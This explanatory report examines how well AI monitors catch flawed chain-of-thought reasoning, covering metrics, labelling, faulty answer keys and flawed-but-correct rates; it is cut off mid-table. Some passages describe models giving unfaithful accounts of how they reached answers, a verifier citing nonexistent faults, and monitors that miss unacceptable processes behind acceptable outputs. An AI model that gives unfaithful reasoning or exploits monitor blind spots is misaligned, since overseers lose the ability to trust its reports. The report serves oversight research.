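# How well AI monitors detect flawed chain-of-thought reasoning, and what access to the answer changes

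## What does it mean to check reasoning rather than an answer?

Large language models usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer. Researchers call this intermediate reasoning a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed how much it helps. When they put a few examples with worked steps before a question, large models wrote out their own steps too. Eight such examples were enough for one model to set a new best score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a standard way to prompt a model. Developers have also trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they act or answer.

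Models write out their reasoning because it improves their answers, but another model can also read the text and look for mistakes. A trace is one complete written solution, divided into steps and ending in a final answer. A monitor is a model that reads another model's trace and reports whether and where the trace goes wrong. A correct verdict does not show that the monitor followed the argument, because the monitor could often have reached the same verdict from the final answer alone.

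### What a monitor does

Some monitors are general-purpose language models that follow a written prompt. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used such monitors on 237 physics solutions that three leading models had written in numbered steps. The prompt told the monitor to act as a physics expert and find the first step that asserts something false. The monitor returned a yes-or-no verdict, a step number, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence explanation. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, calls such monitors critic models.

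A process reward model, by contrast, is trained to assess each step of a trace, and it returns a prediction or a numerical score for each one. Its training data typically consists of solutions with labels on individual steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts it with the outcome reward model, which assigns a single reward at the final answer. The distinction between trained scorers and prompted critics has become a little less clear. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes "generative" versions that write a critique of a step before scoring it, which looks much like what a prompted critic does.

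The usual target for both is the first false step, the earliest step of a trace that contains a false statement. That step may not be the one that made the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators a boundary case in which a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical result. Step 2 is still the first false step. Their rules also count an error that is later corrected, but not an approach that is tried and dropped, unless it includes a false statement.

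### One equation, two questions

Suppose the question reads: if 2x − 4 = 6, what is |x|, the absolute value of x? A model produces this trace:

1. 2x = −10
2. x = −5
3. |x| = 5

The correct answer is 5. A monitor that compares the trace's conclusion with that answer accepts the trace, but one that redoes the first step adds 4 to both sides, gets 2x = 10, and rejects it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogue right answers with wrong reasoning, including a case of this kind. In that case, the model computes −5 where it should have 5, but its final answer is still correct because the question asks for the absolute value.

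Step 2 is false, although it follows correctly from step 1, and step 3 is a true statement correctly derived from a false one. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether a monitor should mark a step as an error when, like step 2, it builds on an earlier mistake, so they ask only for the earliest error.

If the question were instead "find x", the trace would stop at step 2 with x = −5. Comparing this with the correct answer, 5, shows that something has gone wrong, but not where. Another trace could reach the same wrong answer through a correct first step, 2x = 10, and a false second step, x = −5. Comparing answers gives the same result for both traces, so a monitor has to read the steps to tell them apart. Localisation means correctly identifying the first false step, beyond reporting that an error exists.

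If a trace starts from the facts of the problem and every step is valid, its conclusion is true. So if the recorded answer is right and the question has only one answer, a trace that reaches a different answer must contain at least one bad step. But a true conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning is valid, because a trace can also reach it through a broken argument or with no argument at all.

A right answer is still evidence of sound reasoning, which complicates the problem in practice. Of the 237 traces that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 130 (55%) had a right answer and no false step. Among the 154 traces with a right answer, 84% had no false step. Leaning towards acceptance is therefore reasonable when the answer is right, but a monitor that accepted all 154 traces on that basis would miss the false steps in 24 of them.

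### The answer-by-reasoning grid

Whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is sound are therefore separate labels, which gives four combinations. The entries below use the question about |x|.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Clean trace: 2x = 10, x = 5, answer 5 | Flawed correct-answer trace: 2x = −10, x = −5, answer 5 |
| **Wrong answer** | Almost empty | Wrong-answer trace: 2x = 2, x = 1, answer 1 |

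Sound reasoning should not reach a wrong answer, so that cell is nearly empty. Solutions fall into it when the question or the answer key is faulty. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question on metal fatigue whose recorded answer assumes a limit of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that picks 1 million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound, so they dropped the question. Zheng and colleagues likewise discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no bad step their annotators could find, and report that these made up less than 1%.

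In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) also deliberately filled the other three cells with mathematics solutions. One set has valid answers and valid reasoning, one has valid answers and invalid reasoning, and one has both invalid. The second set is the informative one, because a monitor cannot judge the reasoning in it by whether the answer is valid.

A monitor can judge a trace in two ways. Independent verification judges each step on its own merits, whatever the conclusion. Consistency checking judges the trace by whether its conclusion agrees with an answer that someone supplied or that the monitor worked out. Both methods normally return the same verdict on clean traces, and both detect an error in wrong-answer traces. Their results differ on flawed correct-answer traces, and also when the monitor has to name the flawed step. A high score on a test made up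 mostly of clean and wrong-answer traces therefore doesn't show which method the monitor used.

Studies define "flawed" reasoning differently. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The result is correct but the method is invalid, so a monitor looking strictly for false statements might miss the error unless the trace states the crossing-out as a rule. Sun and colleagues produce some of their invalid solutions by deleting an essential step or shuffling the steps, so the remaining sentences can all be true even though the argument no longer holds. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing derivation as an error merely because the justification is incomplete, whereas Zheng and colleagues count missing justifications if they affect the validity of the solution. A trace with the same gap could therefore be labeled "flawed"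 in one study and "clean" in another, so figures from the last three studies are not directly comparable.

### How an answer reaches a monitor

A monitor that checks consistency needs an answer to check against. This can be the reference answer, the one recorded as correct for the question, but the monitor still has an answer when the reference answer is withheld.

An answer-blind monitor is given the question and the whole trace, including its conclusion, but no reference answer. It can still test the conclusion directly. In the "find x" version, substituting −5 into the equation gives −14 instead of 6, so the monitor can detect that the trace has failed without examining any of its steps. Yeadon and colleagues prevented this check in one experimental condition by showing the monitor one step at a time and hiding everything after it.

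The monitor can also solve the problem itself. Sun and colleagues looked for this in the written reasoning of models that were grading solutions. They distinguish "independent solving", in which the grader works out its own solution and compares the submitted one with it, from "step tracing", in which it checks each submitted step. Another language model sorted the reasoning into these categories and matched human judgement on 74% of a sample of 100, so the classification is somewhat rough. Independent solving is easy to understand, because a model that finds 2x − 4 = 6 trivial needs less effort to write down 5 than to work out what someone else did with the equation. Hiding the reference answer doesn't prevent this. On a hard problem, the monitor may get its own solution wrong and then judge the trace against that wrong solution.

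Finally, someone can give the monitor the answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a "reference-guided" baseline, in which the verifier receives the true answer along with the problem and the solution. In one condition, Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors a certified answer, meaning one that the prompt presents as known to be correct. An experimenter can also certify a false answer in this way.

The answer to the question about |x| is 5 whether the monitor reads it in the trace, computes it or receives it in the prompt. The monitor can't tell from that answer whether 2x = −10.

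### Sound steps and faithful steps

A chain of thought is sound if its written steps are true and each follows from what came before. Faithfulness is a separate property, which concerns whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful chain of thought to identify the factors that causally mattered and correctly describe how they led to the output, but not to report every internal operation.

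A model's explanation can be sound but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers examined the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with internal features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That description is correct arithmetic, so a monitor checking for false steps should pass it, even though it reveals nothing about the lookup.

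A trace can also be flawed but faithful, as when a model loses track of a sign and writes down exactly that. Barez and colleagues grant that a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also list soundness among the criteria jointly necessary for a faithful explanation, so the literature does not always use these terms consistently. Some traces are both flawed and unfaithful. In another of their examples, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the correction. The 16 is a false step, and the unexplained 13 suggests that the model did some work it never wrote down.

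Unfaithful traces are hard to count because faithfulness, unlike soundness, depends on a model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled more than 1,000 traces. They judged 185 of the 790 correct-answer traces to be unfaithful and 189 of the 393 wrong-answer traces to be faithful, so a right answer is a poor guide to faithfulness. But the experts worked from visible clues such as skipped steps, and they put more than half of the traces they called unfaithful into a category that covers gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. Many of those are also failures of soundness, so the study's totals do not cleanly separate the two properties.

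Reading a chain of thought is not enough to determine whether it is faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the model answers directly from the prompt and the trace only looks plausible. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a perfectly consistent chain could be either genuine step-by-step reasoning or an explanation composed afterwards. To tell which, an investigator has to intervene, for instance by altering a step to see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internals. Soundness is easier to study in this respect, because an expert can, at least in principle, tell from the text alone whether 2x = −10 follows from 2x − 4 = 6.

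### Why training and oversight depend on the difference

Researchers were training models on reasoning steps before the present interest in monitors. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, and found similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. They paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions, as PRM800K. For wrong solutions, they supervised the model only up to the first incorrect step. The process reward model they trained on these labels was better than an outcome-trained one at picking a good solution out of many, and solved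 78.2% of a set of test problems.

However, they graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. The result therefore shows that step labels help a model find right answers, but not that the model can find false steps. Zheng and colleagues later criticized the field's evaluations of process reward models for the same reason, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the two abilities as different properties that need separate measurements.

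Much current training still rewards only the final answer. The trace with 2x = −10 therefore earns full marks on the question about |x|, and training strengthens whatever produced it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, and that in theorem proving there may be no final answer to compare. They therefore trained a verifier to find faults in proofs without a reference solution, rewarding it when its score matched an expert's. This reward had the same problem as rewarding only final answers, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right low score while citing faults that did not exist. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real.

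The same issue arises in AI oversight, where the stakes are higher. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use "monitor" to mean an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. A monitor that mostly checks outputs will miss an unacceptable process that produces an acceptable output. Yeadon and colleagues note that this is similar in structure to the physics errors in their own study. Faithfulness matters more here than in marking algebra, since an overseer wants to know what the model was actually doing. Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the reasoning, for example by rewarding valid steps, might make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They also think such training could lead models to reason more safely, and they leave the balance between these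 effects as an open research question.

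## How is a monitor's accuracy measured?

Researchers measure a monitor's accuracy by running it on traces that experts have labelled and comparing its verdicts with the labels. The result depends on the scoring method, the choice of traces, and the quality of the labels. Depending on these, a monitor that only compares answers can either outscore one that follows the argument or score zero.

### Flags and false alarms

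In the simplest test, the monitor only has to tell flawed traces from clean ones. It flags a trace if it reports at least one error, and otherwise passes it. Two rates describe how well it does:

- sensitivity (also called recall) = flawed traces flagged / all flawed traces
- specificity = clean traces passed / all clean traces

A monitor can get a perfect score on either sensitivity or specificity without being able to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Flagging every trace gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and passing every trace gives the reverse. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested, flagged 94.5% of traces when it had no reference answer. It would rank first by sensitivity alone, at 0.972, but its specificity was only 0.078.

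Yeadon and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy as their main measure of detection:

- balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A monitor that flags everything, flags nothing or flags traces at random scores 0.5, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 0.525. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show whether a monitor tends to miss flawed traces or flag clean ones. A score of 0.7 could come from a monitor that correctly classifies 70% of clean traces and 70% of flawed ones, or from one that passes every clean trace but catches only 40% of the flawed ones.

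The names of these rates also vary between papers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 200 model-written solutions to recent mathematics olympiad problems. They define the "true positive rate" as accuracy on correct solutions, which Yeadon and colleagues call specificity. This report follows most other fields in using "positive" to mean a trace with an error.

Some monitors also return a confidence that the trace contains an error, and the user then chooses a threshold above which to count the trace as flagged. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed trace gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

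- AUC = P(flawed > clean) + ½ P(flawed = clean)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC is useful because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can affect other results quite a bit. Zheng and colleagues had to pick a threshold for two process reward models from the company Skywork, and chose the one that worked best on their easiest problems. When they instead picked the best threshold for each set of problems, the larger model's score on one olympiad-level set rose from 22.9 to 27.1. But anyone who uses a monitor has to choose a threshold, and they can't tell from a good AUC how many false alarms to expect at that threshold. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the monitor found the right step.

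### Scoring the location of the error

On ProcessBench, a monitor has to name the first false step. Zheng and colleagues calculate the share of flawed traces for which it names the labelled step, and the share of clean traces that it passes. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

- F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on clean) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on clean)

The usual F1 instead combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula as Zheng and colleagues but call it "Balanced F1" to avoid confusing the two.

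A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a monitor can't make up for missing nearly every error by passing nearly every clean trace. On Hard2Verify, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.4 out of 100 on balanced accuracy at naming the first error, but 2.5 on Balanced F1. Together, these scores imply that it named the right step in about 1% of flawed solutions and passed about 98% of clean ones.

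Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score of a random guesser, which is too high for this task. Their solutions average 9.3 steps. A monitor that flagged half of the solutions at random and picked a random step in each would name the right step in only about 5% of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 28 and its Balanced F1 about 10. So a monitor that scores 37 on Balanced F1 is doing poorly, but much better than chance.

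Two monitors with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had an F1 score of 57.8 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had 54.6. QwQ identified the erroneous step in 61% of flawed traces but raised false alarms on 45% of clean ones. Qwen2.5 identified it in 39% of flawed traces and raised false alarms on 7% of clean ones. Accuracy on flawed traces and accuracy on clean traces are therefore worth reporting alongside F1.

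Yeadon and colleagues separately report exact localisation, which is the share of all flawed traces that the monitor both flags and assigns to the right step. This equals ProcessBench's accuracy on flawed traces. It excludes clean traces, so false alarms on them don't lower the score. It also treats a missed error the same as a flag on the wrong step, so the paper separately counts early flags, late flags, and missed errors.

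Flagging more traces also raises exact localisation by luck, since a monitor can only hit the right step in a trace it flags. To correct for this, Yeadon and colleagues work out what a monitor would score if it flagged the same traces but picked the step at random. A flagged trace with n steps then contributes a 1/n chance of success, and an unflagged one contributes nothing. If L is the observed score and "chance" is the average of these contributions over all flawed traces, then:

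- skill score = (L − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose there are ten flawed traces of ten steps each. A monitor that flags all ten and locates four errors has L = 0.4, a chance rate of 0.1 and a skill score of 0.33. A second monitor that flags only five and also locates four errors has the same L, but its chance rate is 0.05 and its skill score is 0.37.

Correcting for chance matters when deciding how close a flag must be to the labelled error. For monitors without a reference answer, accepting a flag within one step of the label mostly gave more credit for luck, although the rule seems reasonable because neighbouring steps are often both defensible as the first error. It raised the average score by 0.111 and the chance rate by 0.136, while the skill score barely moved, from 0.199 to 0.201.

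Picking steps uniformly at random is also a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues found that many errors come early in a solution, often between the second and sixth steps on harder problems, so a monitor that always named an early step could get a positive skill score without reading the solution. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter baseline would guess early steps as often as the monitors do. The skill score also leaves out clean traces, so a monitor that flags every trace can still score well if it locates the errors in the flawed ones.

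### A checker that reads no steps

The clearest demonstration of what detection metrics leave out is a simple program that Yeadon and colleagues call a conclusion-only oracle. It receives the correct answer, flags a trace if the final answer differs, and passes it otherwise. Their dataset has 83 wrong-answer traces, 24 flawed correct-answer traces and 130 clean traces. The program flags all 83 wrong-answer traces and nothing else, which gives these results:

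| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83 / 107 | 0.776 |
| Specificity | 130 / 130 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.776 + 1) / 2 | 0.888 |
| Precision | 83 / 83 | 1 |
| Recall on wrong-answer traces | 83 / 83 | 1 |
| Recall on flawed correct-answer traces | 0 / 24 | 0 |
| Exact localisation | 0 / 107 | 0 |

The AUC is also 0.888, because AUC equals balanced accuracy when a monitor outputs only yes or no. The program reads none of the reasoning steps, yet it has a higher balanced accuracy than the best monitor without a reference answer, Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 0.844.

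The program does so well because most flawed traces in the dataset also have wrong answers. It never flags a clean trace, so its balanced accuracy is 1 minus half the share of flawed traces with right answers. That share is 24 out of 107 here. ProcessBench has a similar mix, with wrong answers in 1,700 of its 2,221 flawed traces, so the same program would get a balanced accuracy of 0.883 there. But its ProcessBench F1 would be zero because it never locates the error. Requiring monitors to do so is therefore a good safeguard against this kind of shortcut.

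Another safeguard is to measure accuracy only on the traces with correct answers. The program passes all 154 of these traces, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. Yeadon and colleagues also report recall separately for wrong-answer traces and flawed correct-answer traces. The second figure is the relevant evidence of independent verification, but it is based on only 24 traces. One extra detection changes it by about four percentage points, and if a monitor's true recall were 50%, its measured recall could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

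The traces are also not independent, because three models answered each question. A confusing question might lead all three to make mistakes, or make all three solutions hard to check. Yeadon and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling the questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's traces together. The resulting intervals account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of monitors, so they can't be used to predict how a ninth monitor would do.

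### When errors are rare

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a monitor treats flawed and clean traces separately. A person who sees a flag usually wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of traces that are flawed, then:

- precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Take a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96, close to Fable 5's results without a reference answer, and give it 10,000 traces:

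| | 45% of traces flawed | 1% of traces flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged | 3,285 of 4,500 | 73 of 100 |
| Clean traces flagged | 220 of 5,500 | 396 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 16% |

About 45% of the traces in the Yeadon dataset are flawed, so nearly every flag the monitor raised would be correct. If only 1% were flawed, the same monitor would raise more than five false alarms for each real error it caught. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.845 in both cases, and its ProcessBench F1 would also stay the same. Its standard F1 would fall from about 0.82 to 0.26, because standard F1 includes precision.

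If 1% of traces contain errors, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.3% for half its flags to be right. A test with 130 clean traces is too small to establish that, because a single false alarm lowers the measured specificity by 0.8 percentage points. Fable 5's measured specificity of 0.961 corresponds to about five false alarms. Test sets with many errors are an efficient way to study whether a monitor can find errors, but they are too small to show whether it would be practical where errors are rare.

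### How experts labelled ProcessBench

Every score so far depends on the labels being right. Long solutions are hard for people to check too, and the way Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench shows how much work it takes.

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four existing test sets: GSM8K, which has grade-school questions, the harder MATH, and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some wrote many tiny paragraphs and others a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redraw the paragraph breaks to make the steps more uniform. They then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets.

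The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. Three of them labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, leaving 3,400.

Annotators agreed less often on harder problems. The first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the retained flawed solutions for GSM8K and 48% for Omni-MATH. For clean solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%. These percentages overstate how often experts agree, because they exclude solutions on which no three annotators could agree. The discarded solutions probably include many of the subtlest cases, so monitors may do better on ProcessBench than they would on an unfiltered set. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering could bias the selection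 of problems and that some labels may still be wrong, especially on olympiad-level problems.

### How the physics labels were made

Yeadon and colleagues started from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. Of its 228 questions in physics and related fields, 178 need no image, and 144 of those have an exact answer to match. They kept the 99 that needed several steps of physical reasoning. They used nine of these for a pilot study and dropped another 11 during labelling, some because the questions were inconsistent or had more than one defensible answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79, which gave 237 traces with naturally occurring errors.

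In the pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. Annotators disagreed most about how to treat approaches that a model tries and then abandons, so Yeadon and colleagues wrote a rule for that before the main study.

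The main study used two separate sets of labels. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two language models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each trace independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the debate and that label. The lead author then combined the two sets and settled disagreements without seeing which set each label came from, a procedure called source-masked adjudication.

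The physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author, as adjudicator, decided the labels for 42 traces, including 16 of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers. Those 24 traces are the most useful for distinguishing independent verification from consistency checking, but their labels also depend most on one person's judgement.

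Using models as labellers can introduce errors into the labels. GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the traces and then helped to label them, so a misconception that led it into an error could also stop it from noticing that error. The physicists' labels reduce this risk, but 63 traces had none. Yeadon and colleagues did not use either debating model as a monitor. They disclose that they accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed traces before testing it as a monitor, and that excluding that model does not change their main conclusion. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, also uses two models as annotators. The models come from different families, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement determines what kind of human review each example gets.

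Disagreement about which step contains the error limits how high localisation scores can go in practice. A monitor that names a different step from the label may have picked one that a competent physicist would also pick. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label all picked the same step, monitors without a reference answer located the error 38% of the time, compared with 26% over all flawed traces. The difference is probably due partly to clearer labels and partly to easier errors, since people tend to agree about obvious errors.

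### Labelling with the answer in view

The labellers in both studies could see the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues also gave their annotators the reference solutions, after finding that even doctoral-level mathematicians hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made their labelling slower and worse. They still told the annotators to check each solution step by step. For the earlier PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem.

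Showing labellers the answer is a sensible way to get better labels overall, but it could give them the same bias that researchers want to measure in monitors. A person who knows that a trace ends correctly may read it less suspiciously and miss a subtle false step. Yeadon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Agreement between labellers doesn't rule out this bias, because people who all know the answer could all miss the same error.

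Such mistakes would favour monitors that rely on the answer. If labellers miss an error in a correct-answer trace and label the trace clean, a monitor that finds the error is scored as raising a false alarm, while a monitor that accepts the trace because of its answer is scored as correct. Suppose ten of the 130 "clean" physics traces contain errors. The conclusion-only program's sensitivity would then be 83 out of 117, and its balanced accuracy would drop from 0.888 to 0.855. A monitor that had flagged those ten would gain on both sensitivity and specificity. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Yeadon and colleagues report labelling the same traces with and without the answer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

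### When the reference answer is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They reported these errors to the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam and used corrected answers in their study. Of the 79 questions they kept, 14 (18%) had needed a correction.

Without those corrections, a model that solved the problem properly would be marked wrong, and labellers might search its reasoning for an error that wasn't there. A model that made the same mistake as the answer key would be marked right. A consistency check that used the same faulty key as the labels would not reveal these marking errors. Zheng and colleagues' rule of discarding wrong-answer traces with no identifiable error removes some of these cases, but not traces that match a wrong key.

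A larger audit suggests that these problems go well beyond physics. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final review by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had correct answers and needed changes only to the wording or the written solution, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 16 out of 99. But the faults did affect scores, since the models they tested gained about 30 to 40 percentage points in accuracy on text questions where they had changed the problem or the answer.

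### Steps that are true but unjustified

Even with a correct answer key and careful experts, a label depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a proof's step 3 makes a true claim without the argument needed to support it, and step 6 contains a plain algebra mistake. Yeadon and colleagues would mark step 6 as the error, whereas ProcessBench's annotators could mark step 3 if the gap affects the proof's validity. Hard2Verify is stricter and gives no credit to a step that relies on a result the solution hasn't sufficiently justified.

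| | Labellers | What they could see | True step with missing justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Paid labellers who matched at least 75% of the researchers' labels in a screening test | Final answer | Negative if the step is unreasonable or relies on a computation that is hard to verify |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three to five doctoral-level experts per solution | Reference solution and answer | Error if it affects validity |
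| Pandit and colleagues | Mathematics experts, with three rounds of review | Official solution | Error |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physicists, two debating models and the lead author | Reference answer | Not an error |

A monitor that flags step 3 would therefore be right on Hard2Verify and wrong on the physics traces. Neither rule is clearly better in general. A proof is supposed to justify its claims, so a gap is a fault, but a physicist solving for a number routinely skips derivations that a reader could fill in.

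Similar differences may explain some of the low scores of monitors trained on one set of labels and tested on another. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on proofs paired with code in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The training labels mark the first unjustified step, even if its claim is true, so the verifier should tend to flag a step earlier than ProcessBench's annotators do. The researchers think this accounts for most of the verifier's gap on ProcessBench, but have not tested it directly.

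## How often does flawed reasoning reach a correct answer?

Estimates of the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning range from close to zero to about one half. They vary partly because of differences between models and problems, and partly because of the choice of judge and the definition of a flaw, including whether an unjustified step counts as one.

### The rate rises with difficulty

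Zheng and colleagues had experts label the solutions in ProcessBench. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This rate was higher on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as much worse than the rest.

Solution length explains little of this rise, although longer solutions give a model more chances to make an error. GSM8K solutions average about five steps and Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If each step were as reliable on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, only 5% to 6% of correct-answer Omni-MATH solutions would contain an error.

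A more likely reason is that sound solutions become rarer as problems get harder. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share s of problems, and still reaches the right answer with probability r when its reasoning is flawed. Then, among its right answers:

- share with flawed reasoning = (1 − s) × r / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Suppose a flawed attempt has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer (r = 0.1). If the model reasons soundly on 90% of easy problems, about 1% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly on only 20% of hard problems, that share is about 29%. The share is higher on hard problems because the model produces fewer sound solutions and more flawed attempts, even though each flawed attempt is no more likely to succeed.

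Open models from 2024 wrote the ProcessBench solutions, so the percentages describe older systems. They may also be slightly low for those systems, because Zheng and colleagues discarded some solutions for lack of agreement, and many of these were probably flawed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same trend under a more lenient rule. Their annotators read solutions by Llama and Qwen models step by step and could disregard minor errors that didn't change the answer. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning still rose with problem difficulty, so the trend doesn't depend on counting minor errors. Larger models did not reliably reason better. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion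 parameters had a smaller share of right answers with flawed reasoning than a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

Generating many solutions and picking the best did not solve the problem either. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning especially inflate pass@N, a score that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. This makes sense because each attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by luck. A model that has no sound way to solve a problem, but has a 1% chance of reaching the answer on each try, has a 92% chance of reaching it at least once in 256 independent tries.

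### Results for newer models

Two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did badly in a study by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those (49.6%) had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers and supported none of them with a sound argument. (The paper also says that 57.7% of sampled solutions to problems from a collection called OpenMathReasoning are flawed. Its table gives 57.7% as the sound share of right answers, which would leave 42.3% flawed.)

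Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from three frontier models of 2026. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contain an error. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 22%, and the range may be somewhat wider because the three models answered the same questions.

Mang and colleagues also tested several 2025 models on 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These figures show that strong models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but they don't estimate how often, because of how the researchers chose the questions. A small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, always with flawed reasoning when it was correct.

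At the other extreme, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a solution's reasoning and answer are almost always both right or both wrong. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference solution and judge both the reasoning and the answer.

| | Solutions | Judge | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
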